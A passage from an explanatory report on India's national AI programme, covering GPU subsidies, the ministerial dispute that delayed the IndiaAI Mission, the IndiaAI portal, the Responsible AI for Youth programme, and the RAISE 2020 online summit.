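The government set a target of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Despite low spending, national capacity had passed 38,000 by December 2025, according to Menon. The government achieved this mainly by signing up private cloud companies and subsidising their customers, which costs little until people use the chips. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the scheme, but users were running only 7,418.

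By August 2026 the government had approved support for 20 Indian AI models, subsidised computing for 237 projects and 58 AI centres of excellence, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Approvals on this scale should increase spending, though they don't show how much the government has paid out.

### How much of the delay was due to the dispute?

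The Cabinet's approval came just over six years after the budget speech of February 2018. The dispute clearly caused some of that delay. About sixteen months passed between NITI Aayog's funding request of May 2019 and the first official sign that MeitY had taken over. Analytics Insight also blamed the disagreement for holding up the national AI centre. Once MeitY started a new proposal, the clearance NITI Aayog had obtained was of little use.

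But NITI Aayog had already taken nearly a year to turn its strategy into a request for money, and the longest delay came after 2020, when MeitY was in charge. The pandemic probably took up officials' time and public money in the first part of that period, but MeitY still won approval for other large programmes. In 2021 the government approved the India Semiconductor Mission, whose main scheme had a proposed outlay of Rs 76,000 crore, more than seven times that of the later AI programme. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation on its own, and AI seems more likely to have been a lower priority than chip and electronics manufacturing.

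AI also changed. In 2018 NITI Aayog had planned for India to mostly adapt technology developed by others. By 2024 MeitY wanted Indian models with more than 100 billion parameters, trained on the main Indian languages. A proposal from 2020 would have needed substantial rewriting to include such models, and worldwide interest in chatbots after 2022 probably gave the government a stronger reason to approve it.

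MeitY's pace after approval also suggests that rivalry was not the main obstacle. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Mission's initial phase had been spent setting up institutions, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines. By then the ministry had been in charge of the proposal for more than three years.

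## What did the IndiaAI portal and the RAISE 2020 summit do?

In 2020, while the national programme still had no funding, MeitY completed two smaller projects, a website about AI in India and an online summit. They resembled the national portal and yearly conference that Committee C had asked for.

### From Committee C's plan to a website

Committee C wanted to model the Indian portal on canada.ai, a website about AI in Canada. The portal would gather information about centres of excellence, university and company research groups, and government departments working on AI. The committee's main reason was to help people who want to work together find each other. For example, a state health department with an idea for an AI project may not know who in India could build it.

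Under this plan, MeitY would own the portal, the National Informatics Centre would provide the technology, and NASSCOM would coordinate. Companies would supply content and experts, and universities research. The committee suggested a budget of at least Rs 10 crore, 1/500 of what it wanted for reskilling. Its list of possible content was long and not very selective, from datasets and market research to book reviews, quotes and "day in the life" posts. The last of the plan's five phases was to track traffic and engagement.

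The IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, launched the portal at www.ai.gov.in on 30 May 2020. Pandey (2020), in *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad, Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal*, reported that MeitY had developed it with the IT industry and that NASSCOM would run it jointly with the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a MeitY unit. Pandey did not mention a role for the National Informatics Centre, even though the article was on the centre's own website, so NeGD may have taken over the role Committee C had meant for the centre.

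The portal offered articles, case studies, research reports, and sections on courses and jobs. It also listed start-ups, investors, companies and colleges, and these listings were the part closest to the committee's original purpose. Hunt (2020) reported in *India launches one-stop AI portal* that MeitY, NITI Aayog and the state governments would share ideas through it. The address had changed to indiaai.gov.in by 24 September 2020, when a press release republished by the Embassy of India, Cairo, used the new domain.

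Chinmaya IAS's *National AI Portal (INDIAai) celebrates its first anniversary today* (2021), a copy of the official release, gives these totals for the first year:

| Content | Number |
|---|---:|
| Articles | more than 550 |
| Start-ups listed | more than 250 |
| Central and state government initiatives | 105 |
| AI case studies | 76 |
| Research reports | 48 |
| Podcasts | 34 |
| Colleges listed | 30 |
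| Investment funds listed | 23 |
| Webinars | 10 |

The portal published more than ten articles a week, a respectable output for a government website. Committee C had wanted the portal's managers to track visitor numbers, but MeitY released none with these totals. The totals also don't show whether anyone found a partner through the listings.

Readers can also submit their own articles. Digital India's *Design, Development, and Deployment of National AI Portal (INDIAai)* puts these at 15% of submissions to the portal's "content pipeline", though their share of published articles could be higher or lower. Most of the material comes from elsewhere, and the portal works more like a magazine with a directory than the meeting place Committee C described, which included live question sessions and discussion groups.

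### Responsible AI for Youth

Prasad launched Responsible AI for Youth, a training programme for school students, at the same event as the portal. Narendra Modi, the Prime Minister, said in a speech that the programme was launched in April 2020, and CIOL, an Indian technology news site, dated both the programme and the portal to early April. But Pandey's report is dated 30 May, the day of the launch, and Indian Bureaucracy's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar interacts with young AI innovators* also gives May. CIOL was clearly wrong about the portal, so 30 May is the better date for both.

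NeGD designed the programme with Intel for government schools. According to Hunt, each state would first nominate ten teachers, and each teacher would choose 25 to 50 students. The students would take online classes and then design AI projects with a social purpose. An independent committee would choose the best 20.

That design allowed for at most 500 students a state, but the programme grew well beyond it. According to Analytics India Magazine, 52,628 students from 35 states and union territories took part in the first phase and produced 2,704 ideas. That is about one idea for every 19 students, so for most of them the programme was probably a short introduction to AI. The organisers took 100 ideas into the second phase.

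EastMojo's *AI based responsible solutions win the day* (2021) reported that the IT minister, by then Ashwini Vaishnaw, honoured the 27 students behind the winning projects in late 2021. One of them, Tejas Shukla from Assam, had built an app that converts between sign language and text. NeGD continued the programme the next year as YUVAi, according to MyGov's *Responsible AI for Youth 2022* (2022).

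### How a website's name became a national programme's name

MeitY gradually extended the name IndiaAI from a website to a much larger programme. Digital India's *National Program on Artificial Intelligence* uses "India AI" for an umbrella programme covering data, skills, ethics, computing, research and a national AI centre. According to Singal's *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre* (2023), seven working groups then wrote a plan for the programme, and MeitY received their report in October 2023.

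In the same year the portal became a division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under MeitY. Digital India Corporation's *INDIAai* wrongly gives 2021 as the portal's starting date; the website opened in May 2020. The move was probably easy to arrange because Abhishek Singh, the head of NeGD, had also headed the corporation for a time, as IndiaAI's *Five innovative ideas from AI Pe Charcha* shows.

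This division became responsible for carrying out the IndiaAI Mission when the Cabinet approved it in March 2024, according to *INDIAai Portal*, an entry in an OECD policy database. The website, the division and the national programme now have nearly the same name.

The website still publishes news, articles and reports, and Digital India Corporation describes it as the content repository for the wider programme. MeitY has also used it to publish policy documents, including a report on AI governance guidelines.

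### Five days online

RAISE stands for Responsible AI for Social Empowerment. MeitY first planned it as a meeting in New Delhi from 10 to 12 April 2020, according to the National e-Governance Division (2020). After a postponement, MeitY and NITI Aayog held it online from 5 to 9 October. The five themes were responsible AI, data, collaboration, ecosystem development and "Empowering a Billion+" (Embassy of India, Bogotá, *Virtual summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Social Empowerment RAISE 2020*).

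IndiaAI published the full agenda. Amitabh Kant, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, was to open the summit, followed by Arvind Krishna of IBM, Mukesh Ambani of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, the computer scientist Raj Reddy, and Prasad. Modi had the longest slot, at 15 minutes. Krishna expected AI to help end lockdowns and to tailor education to each student's abilities and interests, according to Elets eGov's *RAISE 2020*.

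The remaining four days had 39 sessions and seven one-to-one conversations. About a dozen sessions covered AI in a particular field, such as banking, farm supply chains, health care, schools or city transport. Most of the others dealt with broader subjects, including research, data, skills and regulation. The states of Telangana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka presented their own work. R. Chandrashekhar, who had chaired Committee C, was scheduled for a conversation about keeping humans at the centre of AI.

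During the summit, the organisers counted registrations, which rose from about 45,000 people in 133 countries to 61,000 in 140 and then 70,000 in 144. On the last day, India Education Diary's *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions* reported that more than 79,000 people from 147 countries "have participated". This figure follows the earlier ones so closely that it is very probably a count of registrations too. Online events are free to register for and easy to miss, so the actual audience was probably smaller.

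### The start-up contest

The government also ran a start-up contest whose winners were to present their products at the summit. MyGov's *Indian Entrepreneurs Solving Social Issues* (2020) reports 299 applications. A jury shortlisted 40, chose 15 winners and gave six others special mentions.

Most of the top-placed products were practical tools, each designed for one job. SigTuple built a system to digitise microscope slides of blood and urine samples, and CogniAble used machine learning to detect autism early. TartanSense made a weeding robot that reduces the chemicals farmers need. Nayan looked for traffic hazards in crowdsourced road footage, and GingerMind.ai had an app that identifies objects and reads text for people with impaired vision.

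Gnani.ai, a speech technology company that had existed since 2012, received only a special mention in the contest, for its live speech translation. In July 2026 it was among the developers of the 20 Indian AI models that the government had chosen to support under the IndiaAI Mission, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The jury had noticed a type of product that the government later paid to develop.

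### What did "responsible AI" mean at RAISE?

Modi's speech is the best guide to how the government understood the phrase. The Embassy of India, Cairo, published the full text as *Text of PM’s address at the inauguration* (2020). Modi addressed the risks of AI directly in four consecutive sentences, saying that everyone shares the responsibility for ensuring trust in AI, that "Algorithm Transparency" is key to this trust, that accountability is equally important, and that the world needs protection against non-state actors who turn AI into a weapon. He then asked how people could keep human intelligence "a few steps ahead of AI".

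He did not say who should have to disclose information about an algorithm, what they should have to disclose, or to whom. He warned about weapons in the hands of terrorists and other private groups but did not mention armies, police forces or intelligence services, which have more money and data.

Much more of the speech dealt with development and growth. Modi wanted India to become a global hub for AI and described the country's digital identity system, payment network and rural internet programme as foundations for it. He saw uses for AI in farming, health care, traffic, sewage, energy grids, disaster management and translation between Indian languages. He also said the planned national programme would be for the "rightful use of AI for solving problems of society".

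Modi suggested that parents, teachers and friends observe each child until adulthood and keep a record, from which a system could report on the child's aptitudes. He put the idea to the audience as a question, not as government policy. He thought it would help young people find the right work and benefit governments and businesses. But an employer could also use such a record in a job interview, and an early mistake in it could close off a career. Modi did not mention privacy, consent or a right to correct the record.

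The rest of the summit covered the risks more fully. Five of the 39 sessions had "responsible AI" in their titles and dealt with awareness, regulation, research, data and ethics by design. Others covered explainable AI, governance and consent to the use of data. Some of these discussions were not very critical, however. At the session on regulation, Microsoft president Brad Smith praised India's AI strategy and predicted that India would almost inevitably become an AI superpower by the middle of the century, according to India Education Diary. On the last day, Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, said India's consent mechanisms were on par with those of developed economies, though Parliament did not pass a data protection law until three years later.

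The organisers mostly used "responsible" to describe the purpose of AI, which was to help large numbers of people. Singh explained the summit's name this way, telling reporters that the government wanted to use responsible AI practices "for enabling the masses" (reported by IndiaAI). This meaning is close to NITI Aayog's #AIforAll. It doesn't settle what should happen when a system with a good purpose treats someone unfairly.

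### No roadmap and no second RAISE

Before the summit, India's embassy in Bogotá announced that RAISE would "launch an action roadmap" and try to unite countries behind a joint plan for using AI in health, education and skills. Modi promised slightly less in his opening speech, saying he was sure the discussions would "help create" a roadmap.

The summit's final day included a discussion about a roadmap for AI in India, hosted by the state broadcaster's news channel, with Kant and MeitY's top civil servant, Ajay Sawhney, on the panel. India Education Diary's report of that day covers the discussion but mentions no declaration, joint plan or new money. The summit had some value in publicising Indian start-ups and putting officials in contact with foreign experts, but it seems to have produced no government commitments that anyone could later check.

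Committee C had wanted a high-profile conference every year, with the centres of excellence taking turns to organise it. RAISE was high-profile, but ministries and officials ran it, and Singh said the idea for a summit came from the Prime Minister. There seems to have been no second RAISE. Its direct successor was AI Pe Charcha, a series of online panel discussions that Singh hosted.

India later held larger AI meetings under other names. At one of them, governments agreed on the future of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and its integration with the OECD, according to GPAI (2024).

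The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Earlier hosts had used them to seek joint statements from the governments attending. RAISE, by contrast, was an Indian event with foreign speakers, and its agenda had no time set aside for negotiations.

The youth programme connects the two periods more directly than the summits do. By 2026, YUVAi had become an international challenge under the IndiaAI Mission and had received over 2,500 applications from 38 countries, according to Digital India.
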